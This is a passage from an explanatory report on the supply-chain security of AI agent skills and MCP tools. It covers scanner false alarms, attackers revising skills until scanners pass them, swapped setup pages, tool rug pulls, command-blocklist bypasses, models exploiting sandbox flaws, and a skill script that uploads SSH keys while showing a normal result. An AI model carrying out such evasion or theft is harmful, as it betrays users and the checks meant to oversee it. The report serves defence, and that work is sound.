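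These figures do not show which scanner was right, because a language model produced ClawHub's final verdict after receiving the scanners' results. Koc and colleagues work for the OpenClaw Foundation and NVIDIA, which makes SkillSpector. But a registry that required two of the three scanners to agree would have ignored more than four-fifths of the flagged skills, including any malware that only VirusTotal detected.

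Xiong and Zhang compared ClawHub's scanners with human judgement. Two reviewers labelled 180 skills without seeing the scan results. They flagged any skill with a definite concern that deserved human review, a broader category than malice. The scanner that uses a language model caught 61% of the skills they flagged, VirusTotal 25% and the static rules 22%. The reviewers also found a concern in about 24% of the skills that no scanner had flagged. The sample came from a pool of only 276 skills whose files could be matched exactly to an archived copy, so the rates may not hold for the whole registry.

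### Does the surrounding project help?

Holzbauer and colleagues report that the registries' own scanners flag 46.8% of skills on ClawHub, 23.0% on Skills.sh and 6.0% on SkillsDirectory. They suspected that many of the flags were false, because scanners usually examine a skill without the project it belongs to. A skill that reads cloud credentials may look suspicious alone but normal in the repository of a cloud-management tool.

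To test this, they took skills that both Cisco's scanner and their GPT-5.3 analysis had flagged. They randomly sampled 3,000 pairs of a skill and a repository that contains it, and were able to download the repository for 2,887. For each of these, they checked whether the project's code and documentation matched the skill, and considered the project's age, activity and popularity. Only 15 of the 2,887 pairs (0.52%) still looked suspicious.

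This is good evidence that scanners raise many false alarms on GitHub projects, but it isn't evidence about the 46.8% on ClawHub. The test left out ClawHub's skills because they have no GitHub repository to compare them with. The 0.52% counts skills that looked out of place. It isn't the share of flagged skills that are malicious, since a malicious skill can fit its surroundings well.

The attacker in the Paperclip campaign copied the whole project, so the skills matched the code around them. The maintainers of a popular collection had accepted AIR's skill as a contribution. In both cases, the repository's appearance was poor evidence that the skill was safe. Holzbauer and colleagues acknowledge that a capable attacker could build a repository that looks harmless. A reviewer can learn more by checking who added the particular skill, when, and whether the account belongs to the project's makers.

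### Why most alarms are false

As the *MalSkillBench* scores suggested, even an accurate scanner produces mostly false alarms when malicious skills are rare. Take an invented registry with 10,000 skills, of which 20 are malicious. Its scanner catches 90% of malicious skills and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones, so it flags

- 20 × 0.90 = 18 malicious skills, and
- 9,980 × 0.10 = 998 harmless skills.

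Only 18 of the 1,016 alarms (1.8%) are correct. If a person needs 15 minutes to check each alarm, finding the 18 malicious skills takes 254 hours. Reviewers with that workload may start dismissing alarms without reading them.

Catching more malicious skills would hardly increase the share of alarms that are correct. If the scanner caught all 20, that share would be 2.0%. Halving the false alarms instead would raise it to 3.5%.

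In this example, a clean result is more useful than an alarm. The scanner passes 8,984 skills, of which two are malicious, so the chance that a skill is malicious falls from 0.2% before the scan to about 0.02% if it passes. This reduction applies only to attacks in the skill's files, not to changes that the owner of a linked page makes after the scan.

*Scan Before You Install* (2026) compares its own scanner with four others. On one benchmark, the scanner caught 95.05% of the malicious skills and wrongly flagged 7.06% of the harmless ones, and 96.95% of its alarms were correct. These figures imply that about 70% of the test skills were malicious. In the invented registry, only about 2.6% of the scanner's alarms would be correct.

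### Attackers can try again

Several groups have got test skills past scanners. Trail of Bits bypassed ClawHub's detector, Cisco's scanner and all three scanners on Skills.sh, according to The Hacker News. Yang and colleagues also cite academic studies in which researchers built skills to evade detection.

Trail of Bits concluded that a scanner checks a fixed package, while an attacker can keep changing the package until it passes. Suppose a scanner has a 95% chance of catching each new version of a malicious skill, and the attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of 20 versions gets through is

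1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64, or 64%.

An attacker can learn from each result, so real attempts are not independent and the attacker may need fewer of them. The attacker can also run an open-source scanner privately and submit only a version that passes. Benchmark scores don't measure this adaptation because the benchmark's samples don't change in response to the scanner.

### How to audit a skill's links

The Hacker News advises companies to vet what a skill points to as well as what it contains. A reviewer can do this in seven steps:

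1. **Extract every address.** Search SKILL.md, the scripts, the reference files and any settings. Include package names, repositories and MCP servers, because they also lead to outside content. A script can assemble an address while it runs, so compare the list with the connections recorded in a trial run.
2. **Follow redirects.** Request each address from an isolated machine without running anything, and write down every host on the way to the final page. If that page sends the agent to more instructions or code, add those addresses to the list.
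3. **Identify the owner.** Find the registrable domain and look up its registration record. On a shared platform such as GitHub, identify the account. If a privacy service hides the owner's name, record the owner as unknown.
4. **Compare with the vendor's own site.** Find that site without using the skill's links, and check whether it links to the address. Correct content on the page does not prove ownership, as AIR's copy of the Stitch link showed when it led to Google's real documentation.
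5. **Classify what the agent fetches.** It may be data, instructions or code. The use matters more than the file type, so a plain text page counts as instructions if the agent is supposed to follow it.
6. **Record a hash.** Save a copy of the content with its hash, its final address and the date. Fetch it again later that day, because a page that displays the time or a random advertisement will have a new hash on every visit.
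7. **Remove or copy what can change.** Delete links the skill does not need. Put a reviewed copy of any necessary instructions in the skill's folder, and replace links to code with an exact version from the vendor.

The fourth step is the most likely to need a person. Gen Agent Trust Hub's scanner extracted AIR's address correctly but labeled it as the vendor's.

Suppose an invented skill called harbour-report produces a weekly sales report with charts. It uses a charting program from the invented company Northlake, whose website is northlake.example. The skill has three links:

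- `https://docs.northlake.example/charts`, a guide that the agent reads before it draws a chart
- `https://northlake-setup.example/install.sh`, a script that installs the charting program
- `https://rates.test/today.csv`, a table of the day's exchange rates

| Step | Chart guide | Install script | Exchange rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redirects | To northlake.example/help/charts | None | To a file on storage.test |
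| Owner | Northlake | Unknown | A rates provider, which rents space on storage.test |
| Vendor's own site | Links to the guide | Does not mention the domain and offers a package instead | The provider's site links to the file |
| What the agent fetches | Instructions | Code | Data |
| Hash on a second visit | Same | Same | Same until the next day's rates |
| Decision | Copy the guide into the skill and delete the link | Delete the link and install an exact version of Northlake's package | Keep the link and restrict how the skill uses the file |

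The redirect from the chart guide is harmless because both addresses have the same registrable domain. The guide could still change next week, so the reviewer reads it, saves it in the skill's folder and edits SKILL.md to use the saved copy. Somebody will have to update the copy when Northlake changes its program.

The install script may be an honest volunteer's work, and the reviewer has no proof that it is hostile. The reviewer can still remove the link, because Northlake offers its own package. The matching hashes show only that the script did not change between two visits, so they are not a reason to keep the link.

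The exchange rates change every day, so a saved copy would make the report wrong. Instead, the reviewer has a small script read the file and accept only dates, currency codes and numbers in the expected columns. The model never receives the raw file, which makes it much harder for someone to slip in an instruction. A false exchange rate would still pass this check and end up in the report.

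## How can a client verify that it received what was reviewed?

The reviewer of harbour-report copied Northlake's chart guide into the skill, so later edits to the original could not affect the skill. Copying is not always practical, because a licence may forbid it or the resource may be a running service with no files to copy. In those cases, the client (the software that fetches the resource for the agent) has to compare what it receives with a record from the review.

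### Pinning a page by its hash

The simplest record is a content hash. Let H be a hash function such as SHA-256, which turns input of any length into 256 bits. The reviewer stores H(reviewed), and the client later accepts a page only if

H(fetched) = H(reviewed).

Suppose Northlake's setup page stays on the web and somebody changes one line. The hashes in this table are invented and shortened.

| Day | The line with the install command | Hash of the whole page | What the client does |
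|---|---|---|---|
| Monday, at the review | `npm install northlake-charts@2.4.1` | 7c1e…a90b | Stores the hash |
| Tuesday | `npm install northlake-charts@2.4.1` | 7c1e…a90b | Gives the page to the agent |
| Thursday | `npm install northlake-charts-pro@2.4.1` | e38d…51f6 | Withholds the page and alerts the user |

Only four characters changed, but the new hash looks nothing like the old one, so the reviewer needs the saved copy to find the edited line.

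An attacker can't realistically write a hostile page that has the stored hash, because that would take about 2²⁵⁶ attempts. An attacker who writes both the harmless page and the hostile one could search in advance for a pair with the same hash, but that still takes about 2¹²⁸ attempts. The older function MD5 is unsuitable because an ordinary computer can produce such pairs.

The client has to store the hash somewhere other than the page's own website, because the site's operator could otherwise replace both the page and the hash. It also has to give the agent the same bytes that it checked. If the agent opens the link again instead, the server can send something else the second time.

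Browsers can verify scripts using a standard called Subresource Integrity. When a web page loads a script from another site, the page's author can put the script's expected hash in the tag that loads it. The browser refuses to run the script if its hash differs. The script's host cannot change the expected hash, because the host doesn't control the page.

Links in SKILL.md have no such tag. An author can write a hash next to a link, but then the check happens only if the model runs it. A more reliable option is to bundle a script that downloads the page and prints it only if the hash matches. The author should also delete the plain link, because the agent may otherwise open it directly.

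Under a draft standard led by Cloudflare, a website publishes an index of its skills with an address and a SHA-256 hash for each whole skill, according to specification.website's *Agent Skills discovery*. AgentSkills CLI, a small installer, makes checking the hash mandatory under the current draft. The check catches a file that was damaged or that somebody replaced on a separate download server. It does not catch a change that the publisher makes to both the skill and the index. In the example in Evil Martians' *Ship agent skills like packages*, the firm hosts the listed skill on its own website. A client is protected from such a change only if it keeps the hash from the review.

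### Versions, tags and lockfiles

A version number is a weaker check than a hash. The publisher chooses the version number and may be able to reuse it for different files, whereas the client computes the hash from the files it received. Some registries forbid reuse, but the user then relies on the registry to enforce the rule. Git tags have the same weakness because a publisher can move a tag to a different commit.

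GitHub partly solves this problem with `gh skill`, a command for installing skills that it released as a preview in April 2026. Users can pin a skill to a tag or to an exact commit (GitHub, 2026). Pinning to a tag is safe if the publisher has turned on immutable releases, which prevent even the repository's administrators from changing a release. Because that setting is optional, pinning to a commit is safer. According to GitHub's *gh skill install*, users who pin nothing get the latest tagged release, or the latest commit on the main branch if there are no tagged releases.

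The command also records a hash of the skill's folder in SKILL.md and uses it to detect changes at the source. The hash stays with the skill when someone copies the skill to another project, but malware that can edit the skill on the user's machine can also edit the hash. GitHub does not vet the skills and warns that they may contain hidden instructions or malicious scripts.

`gh skill` skips pinned skills when it updates the others, so the user keeps the reviewed version, along with its bugs, until somebody reviews a newer one.

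A lockfile applies the same idea to everything a project installs. In an example from Deno, a program that runs JavaScript, a project accepts version 5.6.2 or any later 5.x release of a package. The lockfile records that the installer chose 5.6.2, along with a hash of the package's files, so colleagues who install the project later get the same code. Tank, a small package manager for skills, similarly stops an installation if the downloaded archive does not match the recorded hash.

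A match with the lockfile proves only that today's files are the same as those first installed, so a team that wants the lockfile to identify the reviewed files has to create it from those files.

Some lockfiles also let resources change. The one described in Astro's *lockfile* marks each skill as pinned or automatic. In its example, a skill called slack-gif-creator has a commit identifier next to it but follows the main branch automatically. Someone who sees the identifier and overlooks the word "auto" could think the skill is pinned.

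Claude Code plugins, which can bundle skills with other additions, have a similar limitation. *Claude Code Plugin Marketplace* (2026), a developer's guide to the format, explains that a marketplace's list can name the exact commit of each plugin. But users can tie the list only to a branch or tag, so anyone who can edit the list can enter a different commit. Anthropic also lets a plugin come from a zip file or from the output of a command run on the user's machine. If that command downloads something new each time, a commit identifier cannot keep its output the same.

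*Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (Bhardwaj, 2026) describes MCPShield, a tool for MCP that keeps hashes of server configurations in a lockfile. Checking a configuration against its hash would detect a swapped start command like the one in the Cursor flaw, but not a change on a remote server.

### Pages and services that vary

If parts of a page change often, such as a date, an advertisement or readers' comments, a client can remove them before it computes the hash. It then has to withhold those parts from the agent too, because the check ignores them and an attacker could put an instruction in a comment. It is safest to extract only the setup steps, hash them, and give the agent nothing else from the page. If the site's owner redesigns the page, the extraction may fail and cause a false alarm.

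Remote services are even harder to verify. A weather tool's answers should change from day to day, so the client has no reviewed answer to compare them with. The client can hash the tool's definition but not the code that runs on the server.

### What a signature proves

A hash pin requires a new record for every version, which is tedious for software that changes often. With a signature, the client can accept new versions from the same signer. The publisher signs a hash of the files with a private key, which it keeps secret, and gives users a matching public key that anyone can use to check the signature. A valid signature shows that someone with the private key signed exactly these files, but not that anyone reviewed them, so users can receive a signed update that nobody has reviewed.

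NVIDIA signs its skills only after reviewing them through scans and evaluations. Its *Verify Signed Agent Skills* describes a signature file that covers every other file in the skill's folder. Verification fails if someone changes one of those files or, in strict mode, adds a new one. Users can choose to ignore added files, which is risky if a signed script loads whatever it finds in the folder.

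To check the signature, the user needs NVIDIA's certificate, which, under the instructions, they download from the main branch of a GitHub repository. An attacker who took over that repository could replace the certificate and sign altered skills with a new key. A company can reduce this risk by saving its own copy of the certificate when it sets up the check.

NVIDIA states that signing does not prove a skill is safe. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) makes the same point by comparing skills to programs, which can contain malware even when the maker of the operating system has signed them. A skill's signature also covers only the skill's folder, so if AIR had signed brand-landingpage, the signature would have remained valid after AIR changed the setup page.

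Even within the folder, a valid NVIDIA signature can cover files that the security scan never examined. According to NVIDIA's *A Trust Pipeline for Agent Skills*, the scan leaves out certain subfolders, including the one for evaluation material, but the signature covers them by default.

Skills do not yet generally have to be signed. Bhardwaj reports that, as of February 2026, OpenClaw did not require signing for publication. A client that accepted only signed skills would probably have to reject most of what such a registry offers.

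### Is it the expected signer?

Anyone can create a key, so a valid signature may come from the wrong party. The attacker who copied Paperclip could have signed every file as getpaperclipai, and a client that accepts any valid signature would have accepted them. To reject them, the client must already have a record that Paperclip's makers publish as paperclipai.

An Internet-Draft hosted by the internet standards body IETF (2026) would tie a skill's identity to its address. Anyone can submit such a draft. Under this one, a skill declares a trust root such as `https://github.com/example-org/`, and an agent must reject the skill if the skill's address does not start with that text. Without the final slash, the address of an account called example-org-tools would also match. But an impostor can declare their own account as the trust root, so the client still has to get the correct trust root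 from somewhere other than the skill.

A client can also check a file's provenance, meaning where it came from. A provenance record lists the source repository, the exact commit and the build instructions. The SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) framework grades how well a project records and protects its build process. Developers often sign provenance records with Sigstore so that they don't have to protect a signing key for years. The developer or build service proves its identity, receives a certificate valid for a few minutes, and signs the record. Sigstore then adds the signature to a public log. The certificate identifies the account or build process that signed the record, and a client can check that this is the one it expects.

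GitHub has published such records for its command-line program since version 2.50.0, but they don't cover the skills that people install with it.

Provenance would have made the postmark-mcp impersonation easier to spot, because the package could not have had a genuine record linking it to Postmark's repository. Provenance would have been less useful against the Paperclip copies. The malicious setup document was openly in the attacker's repository, and an accurate record would have led there.

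### Protecting updates

The signature on an old version remains valid after a better version comes out. Suppose version 1.2 of a skill has a security flaw that version 1.3 fixes. Someone who controls a download server can keep sending version 1.2 with its genuine signature, and the client will accept it.

The Update Framework (TUF), a design for software updaters, prevents this with four kinds of signed file:

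- The root file lists the keys that the client should trust for each job, and how many of them must sign.
- The targets file lists the available downloads with their hashes.
- The snapshot file gives the current version number of the targets file.
- The timestamp file identifies the current snapshot and expires soon, often within days.

The client starts from a root file that it already has, then fetches the timestamp, snapshot and targets files in turn, and finally the download. It rejects any of these files if it has already seen a higher version number, so the server cannot make it accept an older list. If the server keeps sending an old timestamp, the client reports an error once that timestamp expires.

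TUF can also require several people to sign an important change, so that one stolen key is not enough to approve it. It offers no protection if the authorised publisher signs a hostile release. For example, the developer of postmark-mcp was authorised to publish the package's hostile version 1.0.16, so TUF would have delivered it. Sigstore distributes its own trusted keys through TUF, but GitHub's and NVIDIA's instructions for skills do not mention TUF.

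### Signed tool definitions for MCP

Bhatt, Narajala and Habler (2025), in *ETDI*, propose signatures and renewed consent for MCP tools. ETDI stands for Enhanced Tool Definition Interface, and it works as follows:

1. A tool's provider creates a pair of keys and gets the public one to clients, for example through a trusted registry.
2. The provider writes a definition with the tool's name, description, input and output formats, version and required permissions, and signs all of it.
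3. The client checks the signature before the user or the model sees the tool. It can hide or block a tool whose signature is missing or invalid.
4. The user approves the tool. The client stores the version, the permissions and a hash of the definition.
5. When the client meets the tool again, it compares the definition with the stored record. It asks for approval again if the version is newer, or if the content has changed under the same version number.

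In a rug pull, the provider itself turns hostile and still has the private key, so its signature on the new definition is valid. The only protection is the new request for approval. That would help against a hostile description like the one in Invariant's example, but only if users still read the text after approving many harmless edits.

When a client receives an older version, the published pseudocode logs a warning and leaves the decision to the client's policy. If the developer hasn't added a policy, the code then stores the old version as approved without asking the user. An attacker could use this gap to bring back a version with a known flaw.

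A more basic limit is that the server's behaviour can change while the definition stays the same. Bhatt and colleagues' example of a rug pull is a wallpaper tool whose provider alters the server so that it also uploads financial documents, while the version number stays at 1.0. If the signed definition is unchanged, its hash matches and ETDI does not request approval. A definition can also include a hash of the tool's programming interface, but the wallpaper tool could start copying files without changing its interface. Bhatt and colleagues add permission checks for individual actions, which could block the upload only if the tool cannot bypass them.

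The ETDI paper links to a prototype but does not report how many attacks it stopped or how many approval requests it caused. ETDI does not appear to have solved the problem for MCP. *ProbeID* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the protocol's security interest group still listed tool identity and changes at run time as open problems in June 2026.

### Comparing a tool's answers

Chen and colleagues designed ProbeID to detect changes in a tool's behaviour directly. While the tool is still trusted, the client sends it up to 512 test inputs, called probes, and stores the answers. Before using the tool later, the client secretly picks some of the probes and sends them again. It removes fields known to vary, such as timestamps, and measures how far the new answers are from the stored ones. If the average distance is too large, the client refuses to use the tool.

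Suppose that a changed tool gives different answers to a share φ of the probes. The chance that m randomly chosen probes include at least one of these is about

1 − (1 − φ)ᵐ.

If φ is 5%, 32 probes reveal a difference 81% of the time and 64 probes do so 96% of the time. If none of the stored probes triggers the change, φ is zero and running more of them will not reveal it.

The client may also have to choose between several tools with the same description. Chen and colleagues prove that the closest match is the right tool with probability at least 1 − δ if the number of probes satisfies

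m > (2/γ²) × ln(2N/δ),

where N is the number of candidates and γ is how much further from the stored answers every wrong tool is, on a scale from 0 to 1. For nine candidates and a 5% risk of error, 48 probes are enough if γ is 0.5. With 18 candidates the figure rises only to 53. But if γ is 0.1, nine candidates need 1,178 probes, more than twice what the client stores.

In a test with eight impostors that copied the right tool's description, ProbeID chose correctly in 95.6% of cases. Methods that read only the descriptions did little better than chance (11%). The test included a tool only if at least one impostor gave detectably different answers, so the result somewhat overstates ProbeID's accuracy. When Chen and colleagues allowed ProbeID to abstain, it made no errors but reached a decision in only 15.3% of cases. A plain check for identical answers did as well as their distance measure.

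More often, a client needs to check whether a single approved tool has changed. For eight tools whose changes the probes could trigger, the plain check accepted the altered version 15.4% of the time with 8 probes, 0.6% with 32 and never with 64. For two other tools, none of the stored probes triggered the change, so the check always accepted the altered versions.

Chen and colleagues also tested the check in a working agent on 16 tasks with altered tools. They replayed the agent's calls on the original tools to see which answers were wrong.

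| | Without the check | With the check |
|---|---|---|
| Calls that returned a wrong value | 93 of 1,476 | 20 of 1,159 |
| Tasks that received at least one wrong value | 15 of 16 | 9 of 16 |

The benchmark scored every task as a success in both conditions, so someone who judged the agent by its task scores would not have noticed the wrong values.

This approach has trouble with tools whose answers vary naturally. Chen and colleagues tested 59 tools on 16 real MCP servers, and 16 of the tools gave varying answers even without an update. The client can raise its threshold to allow for some variation, but this also lets small hostile changes through. In another test, changes that affected one input in twenty got past the check on 14 of 22 tools, even when the client used every stored probe. Removing a variable field from the comparison is also risky because an attacker can put false information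 there.

Chen and colleagues pinned every server to an exact version, but over eleven weeks 7 of the 59 tools still changed their answers beyond their usual variation. Three were weather tools with new data. Another, which recommends Amazon documentation, eventually gave completely different answers. The other three changed the form of their error messages after a reinstallation, because the pinned software accepted a range of versions of another library. A lockfile that covered that library would have prevented those three changes. None of the seven changes was evidence of malice, but a strict check would have raised an alarm for all of them.

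ProbeID also checks only a tool's answers, so it would have missed the hidden copying in postmark-mcp. Each probe of such a tool sends an email unless the client uses a test account. A full check can need 512 calls, which takes minutes with a slow remote tool. If the tool was already hostile when the client stored its answers, the hostile behaviour will pass later checks.

### Changes during a run

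A resource can change in the seconds between an agent's check and its next action. For example, an agent might confirm that a chat channel contains only colleagues, but an outsider could join before the agent posts a confidential file there.

In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) built TOCTOU-Bench to study problems that arise between time of check and time of use (TOCTOU). They started with 97 tasks from AgentDojo, an existing test set that covers banking, chat, travel and office work, and removed prompt-injection tasks and tasks with only one tool call. They judged by hand that 56 of the remaining 66 tasks had a step that relied on an earlier check.

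They then tried three defences with GPT-4o, a model from 2024:

- **Rewriting the request** so that the agent would avoid separate checks and actions. The number of vulnerable plans fell from 55 to 53.
- **Monitoring the sequence of tool calls** for risky pairs. The monitor caught 25% of the vulnerable cases in the benchmark's model solutions, but only 14% in the agent's own plans.
- **Fusing two tools into one**, so that the check and the action happen together. In the chat tasks, this cut the average gap from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds.

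With all three defences, the share of completed runs that contained a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%. If each of the 66 tasks counts once, that is a drop from about eight runs to five, which is too small to establish much. The shorter gap between checking a resource and using it is a clearer gain, but nobody attacked the agents in these tests. An attacker who reacts automatically or changes the resource repeatedly may still succeed within a fraction of a second.

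*The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* reports that later work on browser agents found the same weakness in ten open-source programs. The survey also describes a flaw in Claude Code, since fixed, in which code from an untrusted project could run before the user accepted the dialog asking whether to trust the project.

A client can make sure it uses exactly the setup page or install script it checked by saving the file, checking the saved copy and using only that copy. This doesn't work for a chat channel or a bank balance, because the agent needs the current state. The service then has to check and act in a single operation, for example by posting a file to the channel only if its member list hasn't changed.

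| Method | What it proves | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Version number or tag | The publisher uses the same label | New files under the old label, unless the release is immutable |
| Content hash | The bytes are the same as those on record | Harm that the reviewer overlooked, and anything behind a link |
| Lockfile | Later installations match the recorded one | A recorded installation that was already hostile |
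| Signature | Someone with the private key signed these files | Harmful content, an unexpected signer, an outdated version |
| Provenance | Which source and build process produced the file | Harmful code in that source |
| The Update Framework | The file is authorised and reasonably current | A hostile release by an authorised publisher |
| ETDI | The provider signed the definition and the user approved it | New behaviour behind the same definition |
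| ProbeID | The answers to the chosen probes are close to the stored ones | Other inputs, hidden side effects, small changes in variable answers |
| Fused check and action | Little time passes between them | Changes within the remaining gap |

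## When should a resource be checked again, and what limits the harm if a check fails?

When a page or tool definition no longer matches the client's record, the client can refuse to use it. Somebody then has to review the new version, or the agent's work stops. A tool may need another review even if its definition still matches. A company can review resources on fixed dates, start a review whenever a hash changes, or check publishers with a history of changes more often.

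### Dates and hashes

The simplest approach is to recheck every resource on a fixed schedule. If a company has N resources and checks each one every C days, it needs N/C checks a day, and no result is more than C days old. Bharti estimates that covering the 18,966 servers in the official MCP registry would take about 2,700 checks a day on a weekly cycle and 630 on a monthly one. Most of these checks would be on text that has not changed.

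With a hash trigger, software compares the hashes, and a new review starts only after a mismatch. Bharti counted 38.7 changed descriptions a day over the last 30 days of his data, or about 2 per 1,000 entries. Reviewing the whole registry's changes at 15 minutes each would take nearly ten hours a day. A company using 50 servers that change at the average rate would see a changed description about once every ten days.

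An estimate of this load based on the share of descriptions that change within a month is too low, at about 20 reviews a day, because it leaves out new servers and repeated changes.

Expiry dates are a poor substitute for hashes. Only 13 of the 747 outdated verdicts from Bharti's scanner had passed their expiry date, so a scanner that relied on dates alone would have treated the other 734 as current.

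Hash comparisons also cause false alarms when the software prepares the text differently the second time. Bharti first found 781 outdated verdicts, but 34 of them (4.4%) were false alarms. His scanner had stripped whitespace before it computed the stored hashes, while the later check used the raw text. A stray space therefore made an unchanged description look changed. Using the same code for both hashes avoids this.

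### Why a history of changes is a poor guide

It seems sensible to recheck the servers that change most often. To test this, Bharti ranked servers by how often their descriptions had changed, selected the top 5%, and looked at which descriptions changed in the following weeks.

He did this twice, with 44 and 60 days of history. The selected servers made up 19.3% and 21.5% of the previously seen servers whose descriptions later changed. Including servers that joined after the ranking lowers the share to about 9–12%.

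Past changes help to predict later ones. Among servers present throughout the study, 13.8% of those whose description changed in the first half had another change in the second half, while 2.8% of the others had their first. But after 44 days, only 613 of 12,193 servers (5.0%) had changed their description. Rechecking the top 5% of the ranking (609 servers) therefore covers almost all of this group, and any further checks go to servers about which the ranking has no information. About half of the later changes were on servers that had not yet joined when Bharti made the ranking.

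Ranking by the rate of change instead of the total number of changes did not help, so Bharti recommends a hash trigger plus a regular sweep of the whole registry. His data support this for registry descriptions, although he runs a commercial scanner that reads them. The data don't cover tool definitions or setup pages, so a company can't use them to decide how often to check those. Since new servers change most, a sweep could reasonably check them more often than old ones.

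### What to watch besides the content

Anthropic's *Agent Skills* warns that skills are particularly risky if they fetch data from outside addresses, because the content may contain malicious instructions. It adds that even a trustworthy skill can become unsafe if its outside dependencies change.

According to Anthropic's *Skills for enterprise*, the automatic scanning offered to enterprise customers covers skills that members upload or edit after the customer turns it on. Changing a linked page does not edit the skill, so it would not start a new scan. The customer therefore has to monitor the linked address separately.

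| What to watch | What to record at approval | What should start a new review |
|---|---|---|
| Domain registration | Registrar, creation date, expiry date and name servers | A creation date after the approval, a new registrar or name server, or an expiry date that is close |
| GitHub account | Account name and numeric ID | The same name with a different ID |
| Redirects | Every host on the way to the final page | A new host |
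| Remote MCP server | Endpoint host and tool definitions | A new host or definition |
| Content that agents receive | A hash from the monitor and one from the agent's client | Two different hashes for the same page |

An early warning about an expiring domain gives the company time to contact the owner or copy the page before a stranger can register the name. If the domain is sold, a new registrar or name server may be the only sign that it has changed hands. These also change when a site moves to another provider, so a change is a reason to pause and ask but doesn't prove an attack.

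Anthropic's checklist tells reviewers to confirm where a skill's links redirect, and the monitor has to repeat that check.

Cloaking is harder to detect. The agent's client can help by saving each page it gives to the model and reporting the page's hash. If the monitor received a page with a different hash at about the same time, a reviewer can compare the two copies. The difference may be innocent, such as a page in another language.

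Monitoring at intervals also misses short attacks. If an operator puts up a malicious page for one hour, a daily check will probably miss it, so the client still needs to check the content each time the agent uses it.

### Who decides whether a change is routine?

After a mismatch, the reviewer has to compare the old text with the new. A corrected spelling can pass quickly. A new command, host, package, request for credentials or instruction to hide something from the user needs a full review. The size of a change is a poor guide to its risk, since one added line made postmark-mcp copy emails.

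The reviewer should also find out who made the change and whether it is part of a published release. If the project's makers can confirm the change, the reviewer should contact them using details from their own site, not from the changed page.

Anthropic advises companies to treat every skill update as a new deployment that needs a full security review, and not to let authors review their own skills. It also recommends pinning versions in production. On the Claude API, a request that doesn't specify a version gets the latest one, so anyone in the workspace who uploads a new version immediately changes what production agents run.

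Anthropic's *Skills as institutional knowledge* has the owner of a company policy sign off on changes to a skill that applies it. The owner can judge whether the rules are right but may not recognise a hostile install command, so someone responsible for the data and accounts the agent can reach should make the final decision. A scanner can help sort the changes, but neither the scanner nor the agent should approve them.

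This procedure slows down security fixes. OWASP's *Agentic Skills Top 10* (2026), a draft guide from a software security non-profit, uses "update drift" to describe both users missing a fix and their software automatically installing a hostile update. It recommends that companies have a person approve every skill update, but also cites a count of 12,812 OpenClaw installations that attackers could have taken over through known flaws. When a fix is urgent and nobody has time to review it, the company can switch the skill off until somebody does.

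### Limiting what a bad resource can do

Some hostile changes will get past both the review and the monitor. The harm they do depends on what the agent can access.

| Measure | An attack it stops | An attack it does not stop | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal registry of approved copies | A page swap like AIR's | Harmful content that the reviewer overlooked | Somebody has to update the copies |
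| Network access by allowlist | A download from an unlisted lookalike domain | A hostile change on an allowed host | Tasks fail until somebody adds the hosts they need |
| Sandbox | Theft of files outside the sandbox | Misuse of files inside it | Setup work and sometimes slower runs |
| Few credentials | Theft of keys the agent does not need | Misuse of the keys it does need | More accounts and logins to manage |
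| Consent before running fetched code | An installation the user knows nothing about | An installer that the user wrongly trusts | Interruptions |

**Approved copies.** OWASP recommends that companies keep an internal mirror of approved skills. The mirror also has to include the pages and packages that those skills fetch, or the agent will still go to the original addresses. This can be a lot of work, since about half of the skills in PromptArmor's collection refer to external resources. The company also has to keep other copies from taking priority. OWASP says that OpenClaw prefers a skill in the current workspace to a centrally managed one, so an attacker who can write to a project folder can override the approved copy.

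Skills on the Claude API have no network access and cannot install packages while they run, so an agent there could not have opened AIR's setup page. In Claude Code, a skill has the same network access as any other program on the user's computer.

An allowlist is a compromise between these two, but shared hosts weaken it. PromptArmor found 49,075 skills that refer to major cloud services. If a company allows every address on a cloud provider's storage domain, an attacker can rent space there and the allowlist will permit that content too. The list should name the specific account or storage area wherever the software supports it.

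Lists of forbidden commands are a weaker defence than allowlists because whoever writes one has to anticipate every dangerous command. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* describes ShellSieve, a tool that searched for ways around 1,709 such lists from GitHub. Depending on the type of bypass, between 69.0% and 98.6% of the lists were vulnerable.

The slowdown from sandboxing can be moderate. The same survey reports that IsolateGPT, a system that separates an agent's components, added less than 30% overhead on most test queries. However, a sandbox has to be turned on to protect the user, and OWASP notes that OpenClaw runs tools directly on the user's machine in the main session unless the user sets up isolation.

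Sandboxes can also have flaws. In one benchmark that the survey covers, capable models found and exploited weaknesses that researchers had deliberately left in containers. At the hacking contest Pwn2Own Berlin 2026, contestants demonstrated vulnerabilities in Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Cursor. The rules excluded attacks that worked only with the agent's permission checks switched off.

**Credentials.** OWASP recommends giving agents their own accounts, with limited permissions and keys that the company replaces on a schedule. In the Paperclip campaign, an agent running under a separate account with access to few passwords and keys would have exposed much less. PORTICO, a research system also in the survey, goes further and withdraws each permission as soon as the subtask that needed it ends.

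**Consent.** A useful consent request shows the full command, the final host and whether the content matches a reviewed copy. According to the survey, a review of 290 reports of agent misuse found that users often had to choose between giving the agent unrestricted access to their files and constantly approving its actions.

The request can also come too late. According to ramimac.me, a skill can contain a command that runs as soon as the skill loads. In Claude Code, a flaw that Anthropic has since fixed let a malicious repository send out data, including API keys, before the user confirmed that they trusted it. For MCP, the safeguard depends on the client. TechInformed's *NSA warns enterprises over security gaps in AI agent protocol* reports that the specification acknowledges the protocol cannot enforce consent.

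### Observing an agent from outside

A company can also record what an agent does and look for actions that no task should involve. The agent's own log is not enough for this, because when the agent runs a script, the log may list only a successful command, not the files the script opened or the hosts it contacted.

In *AgentSpy*, Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2026) collect this information from the operating system. They run the agent in a small virtual machine and record the programs it starts, the files those programs open and their network connections, including any script's activity. Fixed rules then raise an alert if, for example, a program opens a private key or contacts a host not on the task's list.

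In one example, an altered citation-checking skill has the agent run a script called sync_cache.sh. The script uploads the user's SSH keys and then performs the expected check, so the result looks normal. The agent's log contains only one successful command, but system records show a program opening a key and connecting to an unknown host.

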